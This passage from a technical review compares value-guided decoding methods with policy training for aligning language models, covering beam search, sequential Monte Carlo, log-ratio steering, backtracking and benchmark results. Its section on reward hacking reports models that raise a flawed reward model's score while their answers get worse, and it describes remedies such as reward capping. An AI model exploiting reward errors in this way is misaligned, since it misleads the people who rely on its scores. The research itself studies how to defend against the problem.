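$$\left( \log K - \frac{K-1}{K} \right) \left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil$$

With $K = 4$, a 256-token answer generated in 32-token blocks can diverge by up to 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for ordinary best-of-4.

Value-guided beam search keeps several partial answers, or beams, at once. It extends every beam with each candidate token and keeps the results with the highest values. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this method can fail even when every value is exact, because it always takes the highest values.

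In a 20-digit version of their example, the base model writes zeros and ones at random. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after a first 0 is 1/1,024, so beam search ranks answers that begin with 1 higher. With up to 512 beams, it drops every answer that begins with 0 by the tenth digit, and the final reward is 1/512. Sampling answers in proportion to their base probability times their reward gives a reward of 1 a third of the time.

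Soft values help only if $\beta$ is small enough. If answers that begin with 1 earn 0.5 instead and $\beta$ is about 0.08, beam search with soft values still earns 0.5, while the best policy averages 0.67.

### Resampling partial answers

Sequential Monte Carlo also develops several partial answers in parallel, but it selects among them at random, in proportion to their weights. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use learned values to set the weights. They call the exponentiated value $e^{V/\beta}$ a twist function and each partial answer a particle.

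At each step, the software extends every particle with a token from some proposal distribution $q$ and gives it the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)}\, e^{(V(s+a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, which tends to copy promising particles and drop poor ones. For example, if four particles have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, the next set will contain two copies of the last one on average. At the final token, the actual reward replaces $V(s+a)$.

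Over a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the reward, so the target is correct even if the values are poor, provided there are enough particles. The weights also give an unbiased estimate of $Z(x)$, the normalising constant of the best policy. Zhao and colleagues use this estimate to bound the distance between a sampler's output and its target.

The simplest proposal is the base model itself, but it may need many particles. Zhao and colleagues prove that the most efficient proposal for a single step is the reweighted distribution from controlled decoding, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{Q/\beta}$. The weight of a particle is then

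$$w = \frac{\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V(s+a)/\beta}}{e^{V(s)/\beta}}$$

The weight equals one when the value of a prefix agrees with the values of its continuations, and otherwise it corrects for the mismatch. If a prefix had a high value but all its continuations have low values, its weight is low and resampling tends to remove it.

*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that when the number of particles is limited, a twist function that estimates values poorly soon leaves only a few distinct particles. A larger network could predict better values, but it has to run at every step for every particle. Small networks had difficulty learning useful values when the base model rarely wrote the desired text.

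Overconfidence causes a similar problem in mathematical reasoning. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) examines process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. Extreme early scores make resampling almost greedy, so one line of reasoning displaces the others before it is clear whether it works. Entropic Particle Filtering, the paper's proposed remedy, preserves more variety. With Qwen3-1.7B, it beat the standard method on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at every number of particles tested.

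Even successful resampling reduces variety, because many of the final answers may descend from the same early particle. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that, in text experiments, sequential Monte Carlo raised reward only by making its outputs less diverse. An application that answers one user at a time also discards all but one particle.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) applies the method to whole sentences as well as tokens, again with approximate values because exact ones take too much computation. Theory for a realistic number of particles is recent. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which the method is accurate with a finite number of value estimates. They also identify a limit that applies to every method of this type.

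### Steering with a log-ratio

Values can also come from a pair of language models. Under the log-ratio identity, the difference between a tuned model and its untuned twin indicates how much better or worse each token is than average. A developer can apply this difference to a larger model:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a \mid s) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(a \mid s)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

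The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\alpha = 1$ applies the small model's change as it is. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions, and the answer can begin with one of three words:

| First word | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Steered large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 23% |
| Sorry | 30% | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 69% |
| Well | 10% | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 8% |

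The large model would probably have complied, but now it will probably refuse. One pass through each small model gives the ratios for the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to score candidates separately. It assumes that a change that improves the small model's text will also improve the large model's.

Proxy tuning is this formula with $\alpha = 1$. In 2023, Mitchell and co-authors introduced emulated fine-tuning, deriving the same combination from the KL-regularised objective. They used the large model as the base model and the small pair's log-ratio as the reward. The result approximates how the large model would behave if it were fine-tuned like the small one.

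GenARM, by Xu and co-authors, needs only one additional model, a language model trained on preference pairs so that its log-probabilities, summed over an answer, serve as the reward. During decoding, GenARM multiplies the base model's probabilities by the additional model's probabilities raised to the power $1/\beta$. Integrated Value Guidance (2024) combines both kinds of value, using log-ratios to choose individual tokens and an explicit value network to choose among longer chunks in a beam search.

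### The cost of an answer

Let $b$ be the computation the base model needs for one token, $v$ the computation a value network, reward model or small language model needs for one token, and $T$ the length of the answer in tokens. The table gives the total computation for an 8-billion-parameter base model, additional models of 1 billion parameters each, and a 200-token answer. It assumes that computation is proportional to model size, and one unit is the computation a 1-billion-parameter model needs for one token.

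| Procedure | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | $K T (b + v)$ | 28,800 |
| Blockwise best-of-4 | $K T (b + v)$ | 7,200 |
| Top-20 guidance | $T (b + k v)$ | 5,600 |
| Top-20 guidance at 20% of tokens | $T (b + [\,pk + 1 - p\,]\, v)$ | 2,560 |
| Log-ratio from a small pair | $T (b + 2v)$ | 2,000 |

In the fourth row, $p$ is the share of tokens that the software steers. The value network still processes each of the other tokens once, because they are part of the text it will score later. Sequential Monte Carlo with $K$ particles takes about as much compute as best-of-K.

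A larger value network can reverse the order. If it has 8 billion parameters, like the base model, top-20 guidance takes 33,600 units of compute, more than the 25,600 for best-of-8 with a reward model of the same size. Steering only 20% of the tokens reduces the compute for guidance to 9,280 units. This helps explain why sparse steering saved so much compute in the SIA experiments, where the value network was usually as large as the model it steered.

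These figures measure computation, not waiting time. A server can generate the 16 answers of best-of-16 in parallel, and a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Top-k guidance, however, has to wait for the value network's output at each token it steers.

### How small errors grow

Token-by-token reweighting never revisits a choice, so small errors in the values can add up over a long answer. In the earlier three-letter example, overrating by 10% every prefix that ends in *a* raises the probability of *a* from 50% to 1.1/2.1 = 52.4%.

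For a single letter, the change is hard to notice. For a whole answer, we can measure it with the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same answer. Here only the number of a's distinguishes the two distributions, and for long answers that number is approximately normally distributed:

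- After $n$ letters, the expected numbers of a's differ by $0.0238\,n$.
- The standard deviation of the number is about $0.5\sqrt{n}$ in both cases.
- The two averages are therefore $d = 0.0476\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart.
- The total-variation distance is about $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Letters | Separation $d$ | Total-variation distance |
|---|---|---|
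| 100 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 2,500 | 2.38 | 0.77 |

At 2,500 letters, someone who saw one answer could tell which distribution it came from about 88% of the time, although the value function was never more than 10% wrong.

An error of 10% is also small for a learned value. For soft values, a 10% error in $e^{V/\beta}$ corresponds to an error of only $0.095\beta$ in $V$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the network would have to predict $V$ to within about 0.01. An error of 0.1 would change $e^{V/\beta}$ by a factor of 2.7.

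A value function can also fail if its estimates lag behind the text. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes zeros and ones at random, the reward is the share of ones, and $\beta$ is one divided by the length of the answer. The best policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the learned value function gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix one digit shorter. Its estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives 0 and 1 the same score at every step, so the guided model writes random digits, just like the base model. The guided model's penalised reward is 0.50, compared with 0.62 for the best policy.

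Delays like this can happen in practice. For example, a mistake in a proof may be hard to recognise until the next line fails to follow from it. The late value contains information about the previous token, but it can't help choose the current one.

### Going back

Rohatgi and colleagues use this information in an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and VGB takes a random walk on it. Let $g(s) = e^{V(s)/\beta}$ be the exponentiated value of a prefix, or simply its estimated chance of success if the target is to satisfy a pass-or-fail rule. From the prefix $s$, the walk chooses among these moves:

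- It deletes the last token with a probability proportional to $g(s)$.
- It adds the token $a$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, g(s + a)$.

Without the first move, the method is ordinary token reweighting. In the example with late values, the walk deletes the last digit about 65% of the time if it is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1, so 1s are more likely to remain even though the value function gave no guidance when the walk added them.

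The walk reaches the right distribution because each move has the same weight as its reverse once the weights of all moves from each $s$ are multiplied by the base model's probability of $s$. The weight for adding $a$ to $s$ becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s+a)\, g(s+a)$, which is also the weight for deleting $a$ from $s+a$. In a random walk with equal weights in both directions, the long-run time spent at each point is proportional to the total weight of its moves. A finished answer $y$ has only one move, back to its parent, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, g(y)$, so the walk visits finished answers in proportion to this weight. If $g(y)$ comes from the true reward, this gives exactly the target distribution. Errors in the intermediate values affect how long the walk takes but not how often it visits one finished answer relative to another.

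Backtracking makes generation slower. If the values are about right, the walk is almost as likely to go back as forward, so it needs about $T^2$ steps to cover a distance of $T$ tokens, or about 160,000 steps for 400 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a number of steps proportional to $T^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough if every intermediate value is correct to within a constant factor and the final rewards are exact. A run ends at a finished answer only about one time in $T$, so the basic algorithm has to restart many times. A known modification keeps the total number of steps near $T^2$.

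VGB also has a weaker guarantee for values that are accurate only on average over text generated by the best policy. In that case, it gives most good answers a reasonable share of their target probability. For 100 tokens and an average error of 10%, the bound guarantees that at least 90% of the target's answers have their probability reduced by a factor of no more than about 58,000. This bound is loose, but it grows only in proportion to length, whereas the loss from token reweighting can grow exponentially.

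However, neither guarantee follows from a low mean squared error, the usual training measure. A value function can have a low average error and still be useless on the few prefixes that lead to good answers, because those prefixes hardly affect the average. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which no algorithm can recover from this without the true rewards.

Their experiments use a faster version of VGB that stops at the first finished answer, which may bias the results. In one test, a small language model had to complete sequences of brackets so that every bracket closed correctly. It had trained mostly on square brackets, but the prompt contained only round ones. Each method wrote 3,000 completions:

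| Method | Steps per answer | Valid | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8, one token at a time | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, one token at a time | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Picking the highest-value candidate at each token gave valid answers but little variety. With 32 candidates, every valid answer was the same. VGB was almost as accurate and kept the variety, but took 23 times as many steps as token reweighting. A version of VGB with momentum, which is less likely to reverse direction, was much faster. On a wider set of 12 prompts, ordinary VGB matched the target distribution better than token reweighting on every prompt, but the momentum version matched it no better than token reweighting did.

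VGB's advantage was largest when the value of a choice became clear only later in the generation. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a task in which it was hard to predict whether a choice was correct, but obvious one digit later. Once the network had learned the easy positions, VGB found correct answers faster than token reweighting, even in wall-clock time.

The difference was smaller on a task closer to practical use, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote tests for a Python function. VGB came closer to the target distribution of test lengths but was about equal on two other measures. Its advantage in accuracy on this task disappeared when the value network took only the model's internal state at the last token as input, instead of an average over the answer so far.

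VGB can also work without a trained value function. In one test, the same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. The standard method blocks every token that contains an "e", which can lead to dead ends such as "wants to buy two hamburgars". VGB used a rough guess at the chance of success per token as its value function and could delete such dead ends. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the standard method's.

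Sequential Monte Carlo can also undo a bad choice. In the three-letter example with reweighted tokens, a particle that has just added an "a" gets a weight of 0.955 at the next step, and one that has added a "b" gets 1.05. The ratio between these weights exactly cancels the 10% error, so with enough particles the error doesn't build up. However, a particle method can only replace a bad prefix with another it already has, while VGB can go back and write a new one.

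### Values that need no correction

Consistent value functions, as noted earlier, avoid this build-up. In such a function, the value of each prefix agrees with the values of its continuations:

$$g(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, g(s + a)$$

The values are then exact for the reward that gives each finished answer $y$ the exponentiated value $g(y)$. Token reweighting samples exactly from the best policy for that reward, so the only remaining error is the difference between that reward and the intended one. If $g(y)$ is within 10% of the correct value for every answer, no answer's probability is wrong by more than a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The total-variation distance is therefore at most 0.17, however long the answers are. With the inconsistent values in the three-letter example, the distance passed 0.17 within 100 letters.

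The values implied by a policy and its own base model meet this condition, because the ratios of their probabilities average to one at every step. But consistency doesn't make the policy accurate. A tuned model that writes "a" 52.4% of the time is as far from the target as the badly guided model, since the two have the same distribution. Its implied values can be off by more than 10%, and after 100 a's in a row they are about 100 times too high.

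Log-ratio steering is guaranteed to be consistent only if the untuned twin is the base model itself and $\alpha = 1$, in which case the combination reproduces the tuned model. If a small pair steers a larger model, the ratios no longer average to one under the larger model. In the example of the dangerous request, their average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1 under the small untuned model but 1.04 under the large model. Changing the strength also breaks the condition. With $\alpha = 2$, the average is 1.68 even under the small untuned model.

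Integrated Value Guidance found that log-ratios guide individual tokens better than explicit value networks do, and Rohatgi and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the method uses pairs of small models to steer larger ones, but the mismatch may be small when the large and small models make similar predictions. Resampling could correct the mismatch, because the average of 1.04 is exactly the weight that sequential Monte Carlo would give the prefix at that step.

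## Which approach gets better results, and at what cost?

In published head-to-head tests, guided decoding usually does as well as PPO or DPO, and sometimes better. But most of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the guided method's developers usually ran the tests. Policy training at industrial scale has produced far larger gains in reasoning, and the tests don't compare guided decoding with it.

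### Dialogue and summaries

In 2024, Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and measured how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They trained DPO and IPO on fresh pairs of answers ranked by the reward function.

The first test rewarded long answers, because length can be measured exactly and so the reward has no errors for a model to exploit. Token-by-token guidance gave a better trade-off between length and divergence than all three training methods, and choosing among blocks of text did better still. With six candidates per block, block selection matched best-of-50 on both measures. The similar divergence fits the bounds given earlier, which are at most 2.88 nats for three blocks with six candidates each and 2.93 for best-of-50. The researchers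 used these upper bounds for block selection and best-of-K but measured the trained models' divergence directly, so the comparison did not favour the sampling methods.

The second test covered helpfulness and harmlessness, with the larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. Token guidance improved little on the trained models. Block selection helped a lot, but no method matched best-of-K. On summaries, block selection beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K. The value networks were probably the weak point. Given two finished answers, they picked the human-preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model, which best-of-K uses directly. Blocks of 32 tokens also worked better than shorter ones, which use the value network more often.

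A trained model needs less compute to respond because it writes only one answer. Mudgal and colleagues therefore also tested DPO with more sampling, drawing 4, 8 or 16 answers from the DPO model and keeping the best. With the same number of candidates, block selection on the original model still did better on length. They then combined the two approaches. Block selection with 8 candidates on the DPO model gave about the same helpfulness and divergence as block selection with 32 candidates on the original model, so training the weights first reduced sampling by about three-quarters.

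Also in 2024, Han and colleagues tested Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries for faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness. The table gives the average over the three measures.

| VAS compared with | GPT-4 preferred VAS |
|---|---|
| Starting model, after supervised tuning | 75.0% |
| PPO | 60.1% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% |
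| PPO with tree search | 57.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% |

The run with tree search, which explores several continuations before choosing one, used as much computation per answer as VAS, so VAS's advantage over PPO didn't come only from extra computation at serving time. VAS performed about as well as best-of-128 with less than a sixth of the computation. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred VAS to DPO 55% of the time. On MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation, the starting model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and VAS 4.29.

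The PPO result is weaker evidence than the DPO result. On the dialogue data, Han and colleagues tried three PPO codebases and more than 20 settings, but training remained unstable. A developer with more PPO experience might have produced a stronger baseline. DPO is easier to run. However, it learned from existing preference pairs, while VAS directly optimised the reward model that the researchers used for scoring.

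In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested Iterative Value Refinement on dialogue, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 1-billion-parameter value network. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's on 300 prompts:

| Method | Win rate against the base model | Training computation per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Value Refinement | 77.5% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 72.5% | 4.00 |
| VAS | 68.5% | 0.25 |
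| IPO | 66.6% | 4.00 |
| FUDGE | 64.9% | 0.25 |

The last column is in units of $10^{15}$ operations and leaves out the computation needed to serve the model, which is lower for DPO. VAS beat DPO in the paper that introduced VAS but scored four points lower than DPO here. Iterative Value Refinement's 5-point lead over DPO is small for a test of 300 prompts. If the two win rates were independent, the difference between them in one run would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of prompts.

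Guided decoding can also fail. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) got little or no improvement from controlled decoding on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They trained the value function on 10,000 prompts with ten answers each. With one reward model, scores fell even under weak guidance. With another, the best gain was 0.06 points, and doubling the number of prompts didn't help. ARGS, which applies the reward model directly to unfinished text, raised the same model's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87.

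The tests in *Sparse Junction Steering* had the opposite outcome. A trained value network worked well, and ARGS did worse than no steering. One possible reason is that the value function in those tests was usually a language model as large as the one it steered, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the base model's last hidden layer. They suspect a different cause, a mismatch between the training prompts and the test prompts.

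### Reasoning tasks

The clearest failure of policy training comes from a puzzle that Zhou and colleagues used in 2025. The puzzle is a star graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the edges, a start and a goal, and the model has to write the path to the goal. Pretraining on correct paths teaches the model a shortcut of picking the first step at random and then following that path to its end, so with five paths it succeeds 20% of the time.

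REINFORCE and RPO, a variant of DPO, never did better than chance. DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it lowered the probability of correct and incorrect paths alike. Q♯ and controlled decoding both solved nearly every puzzle.

One sampled path in five was correct, so a lack of successes to learn from doesn't explain why policy training failed. Zhou and colleagues think the shortcut is hard to unlearn once a network has learned it. A value network has an easier task because its input includes the candidate step, so it only has to recognise whether that step leads to the goal. The puzzle was already known to produce this shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how often policy training gets stuck on ordinary text.

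The gains were smaller in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter value network. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the unguided model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and only the most common final answer was scored.

| Model and test | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | Unguided, majority of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
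| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 57.0 |

Q♯ had the highest accuracy for a single answer in every row and less than half the divergence of controlled decoding. Its lead in accuracy is modest, since 1.4 points on the 500-problem MATH test is seven problems. The comparisons show which kind of value works better, but they don't show whether guidance beats policy training because they include no PPO or GRPO run.

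Simple repetition did better than guidance in all four rows but used more compute. In the units used earlier, where a 1-billion-parameter model needs one unit per token, eight unguided solutions take 64 units per token of answer length, while guidance with 20 candidates takes 28.

Guiding each solution with the Q♯ network added almost nothing when Zhou and colleagues also used the network to pick the best of eight finished solutions. On GSM8K with Llama 3, accuracy was 85.9% with unguided solutions and 86.0% with guided ones. On MATH with Llama 3.1, it was 54.0% with either.

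The same small network raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest a guided 8-billion-parameter model with majority voting as a low-resource alternative to the large model, since it scored 60.1%. The smaller model uses less memory but more computation, because its eight guided solutions take about 224 units per token of answer length, while one solution from the large model takes 70.

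Policy training has produced much larger improvements. A 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues compares models' scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, before and after reinforcement learning. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, rose from 32.2% to 65.8% with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning, scored 71.0%. The models and tests differ from those in the Q♯ experiments, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

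One reason for the difference may be that policy training can build on its own progress. Guided decoding normally considers only the base model's most likely tokens, which the paper on Iterative Value Refinement lists as a limitation of its method. A useful step with a probability of 0.1% would rarely be among 20 candidates. A policy gradient can reinforce it the first time it appears in a successful answer, which makes it more common in the next round.

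### Diversity and bias

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared policy gradients with Q-learning in theory and on a small path-finding task. They trained a one-layer transformer to write a path between two nodes of a 100-node graph. Both methods changed the model's weights, so the study compares learning rules and doesn't test guided decoding.

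The policy-gradient loss is the same as the loss for supervised training on the model's own correct paths when the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, and there is no KL penalty. Its advantage over ordinary supervised training comes from exploration, which keeps finding correct paths that weren't in the original data.

However, the model loses variety even after every path it writes is correct. Suppose two next steps are equally good and each has a probability of 50%. The model samples one, succeeds, and becomes more likely to choose it again. With a learning rate of 1, a single update moves the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The other step can catch up if the model samples it, but on average the gap grows.

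The proof is short. For $n$ valid next steps with logits $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the distance from an even distribution $U$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, \pi) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k f_k - \log n$$

An update raises the logit of the sampled step and lowers the others by the same total, so the second term doesn't change. Each logit's expected change is zero, but the first term is convex, so these random changes increase it on average.

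The researchers sampled 100 paths for each pair of nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model eventually wrote the same path every time, and further training made it worse on new pairs. A KL penalty kept more variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs. Under the penalty, two equally good steps keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model. This preserves variety if the base model is good, but it also limits how likely a good step can become if it was unlikely under the base model.

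The theorem assumes a reward of 1 for every correct path and no baseline. Under GRPO, the drift stops once all the answers to a prompt are correct, because their advantages are then zero. Variety can still shrink while some answers are wrong.

Wang and colleagues applied Q-learning by treating the model's logits as Q-values and using the highest Q-value at the next node as the training target. When they rewarded the model only for a complete valid path, its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

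This happens because the Q-values in their analysis depend only on the current node and the goal. A move to an intermediate node earns no immediate reward, so its value equals the best value available at that node. From there, the model can write the name of any other node, even one with no connecting edge. The best value at each intermediate node is therefore at least as high as the best value at every other, so they must all be equal, and the Q-values can't distinguish good moves between these nodes from bad ones.

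Value networks for guided decoding can avoid this bias because their input is the whole answer so far, including any invalid step. Controlled decoding and Q♯ also average over the base model's continuations instead of taking the highest value.

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by rewarding individual steps. The model gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move between nodes with no connecting edge. The logit then approaches 1 for a next step that is connected to the current node and can lead to the goal, 0 for a step that meets only one of these conditions, and −1 for a step that meets neither. Because all valid steps have nearly equal logits, the model doesn't favor one over the others.

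These gaps are small, so the model needs a low sampling temperature. If 15 of 100 nodes have a logit of 1 and the rest have 0, sampling at a temperature of 1 picks a valid node only 32% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

With step rewards, Q-learning matched the policy gradient on training pairs and did significantly better on new ones. It also worked on paths generated by an older copy of the model. But the policy gradient used a reward only for the complete path, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the extra feedback.

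### Sharpening the base model

Some of the benefit of training may be available without training or a value function, by making the base model's likely answers even more likely. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add such sharpening to the formula for the best policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the usual best policy, and a higher $\alpha$ shifts probability toward the base model's most likely answers. If the base model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are equal, $\alpha = 4$ changes the probabilities to 87%, 11% and 2%.

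Lowering the temperature of each token has a different effect from sharpening whole answers. Suppose the first word is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A leads to six answers, each with an overall probability of 10%, and B leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%. Sharpening each token with $\alpha = 4$ makes A the first word 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers makes B the first word 98% of the time, because its one answer is four times as probable as any other. To sharpen whole answers one token at a time, the software would have to look ahead, as a value function does.

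Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino instead draw several complete answers from the base model and pick one at random, with weights proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha-1} e^{r/\beta}$. The KL divergence between the target and actual output distributions is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers drawn.

Majority voting is a related form of sharpening. It counts how many solutions reach each answer and picks the most common answer, so it doesn't need the probability of any particular wording. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it raised Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.1% to 85.8% without a reward model or further training.

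These results bear on how far reinforcement learning with checkable rewards extends a model's abilities beyond what it learned in pretraining. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this debate as unresolved. If training mainly concentrates probability on answers that the model already favours, repeated sampling can recover part of the gain, but it uses more compute for each query. The planning experiment fits this account, since the policy gradient ended with one path for each pair of nodes.

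Sharpening can't explain every gain, because it helps only when the correct answer is already more likely than the wrong ones. On the star graphs, the model chooses each first step equally often, so sharpening would leave its accuracy at chance, but a value network trained on rewards found the right step.

### When the reward is wrong

Both approaches can increase a reward model's score while making the answers worse, which is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). According to Mudgal and colleagues, best-of-K in that study gained more reward than PPO for the same divergence.

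Best-of-K also can't make any answer more than $K$ times as probable. Suppose one answer in a million exploits an error in the reward model and scores one point higher than the others. Best-of-128 would return it at most about once in 7,800 attempts. The best policy with $\beta = 0.05$ would write it 99.8% of the time. Policy training might never sample such a rare answer, but if it does, it can keep reinforcing that answer.

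Han and colleagues saw reward hacking in a trained model. On conciseness, PPO reached a higher reward than VAS, but GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries 56% of the time.

Guided decoding can have the same problem. In 2026, Wang and colleagues applied ARGS to Qwen3-8B with guidance strengths from 0.5 to 2 and asked GPT-4 to compare 300 of the answers with the unguided model's. As guidance became stronger, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%.

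They distinguish this from over-steering, in which the guidance pushes the text so far from the base model that even the reward falls. Errors in a value function can contribute to over-steering. When Zhou and colleagues increased the strength of controlled decoding on GSM8K, accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model. In the summarization experiments with Iterative Value Refinement, the rewards of VAS, FUDGE and ARGS declined once the divergence per token passed 0.4 nats, while the reward with the refined value function kept rising. Guided decoding therefore has two sources of error, the reward model and the prediction of its scores, whereas errors in PPO's critic affect only training.

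A simple remedy is to cap the reward. If rewards for whole answers lie between 0 and $B$, the best policy can't make any answer more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the original model, so the KL divergence is at most $B/\beta$. In the ARGS experiment, Wang and colleagues capped the reward at each token, and a cap of 2 prevented reward hacking even with strong guidance. The reward model's scores were lower, but GPT-4 rated the answers higher. But a cap can remove useful distinctions, because all answers above it get the same score. In a test on Reddit questions, capping lowered the average reward of controlled decoding from 3.10 to 2.96.

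Wang and colleagues also worked out which bounded reward would benefit the user most. It gives the maximum score $B$ to every answer whose true reward is above a threshold and zero to every answer below it. The threshold differs by prompt and equals the average true reward the resulting policy earns. In practice, they use a smoother version of this step function.

In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer (reward 1) 90% of the time and a neutral one (reward 2) 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises this to 69%. But with only two answers, dividing $\beta$ by three has the same effect. The new reward differs from stronger guidance only when there are more answers to rank or the threshold varies between prompts.

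The reshaped reward raised the average score of ARGS on Qwen3-8B from 3.23 to 3.33 and that of controlled decoding from 3.09 to 3.23. GPT-4 rated answers from the reshaped reward at least as good as those from the ordinary reward about 67% of the time. Because ties count, two equally good systems would score above 50%.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's method instead relies on a small set of prompts with known correct answers. It combines several language models and reward models, adjusting the weight of each to make correct answers to these prompts more likely. A misleading reward model can get a negative weight. The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice science questions with deliberately faulty rewards and on GSM8K, and report that it made the results more robust without reducing performance.

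Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In a simplified version of the researchers' analysis, each model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 84% of the time. Four models with independent errors reach 98% together. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach 90%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

### What developers use

Leading developers rely mainly on policy training. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K1.5 and Qwen 3 among the models that use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Zhou and colleagues, who favour value-based methods, also write that most leading models are trained with policy-based methods. Lambert and Yang and colleagues gave similar accounts in 2026. Developers publish few details about how they run their models for users, so guided decoding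 may be more common than these sources suggest.

Training a policy with a value function also takes more resources, which is partly why GRPO leaves out PPO's critic. According to the survey, the critic's inaccurate estimates can make training on long answers unstable.

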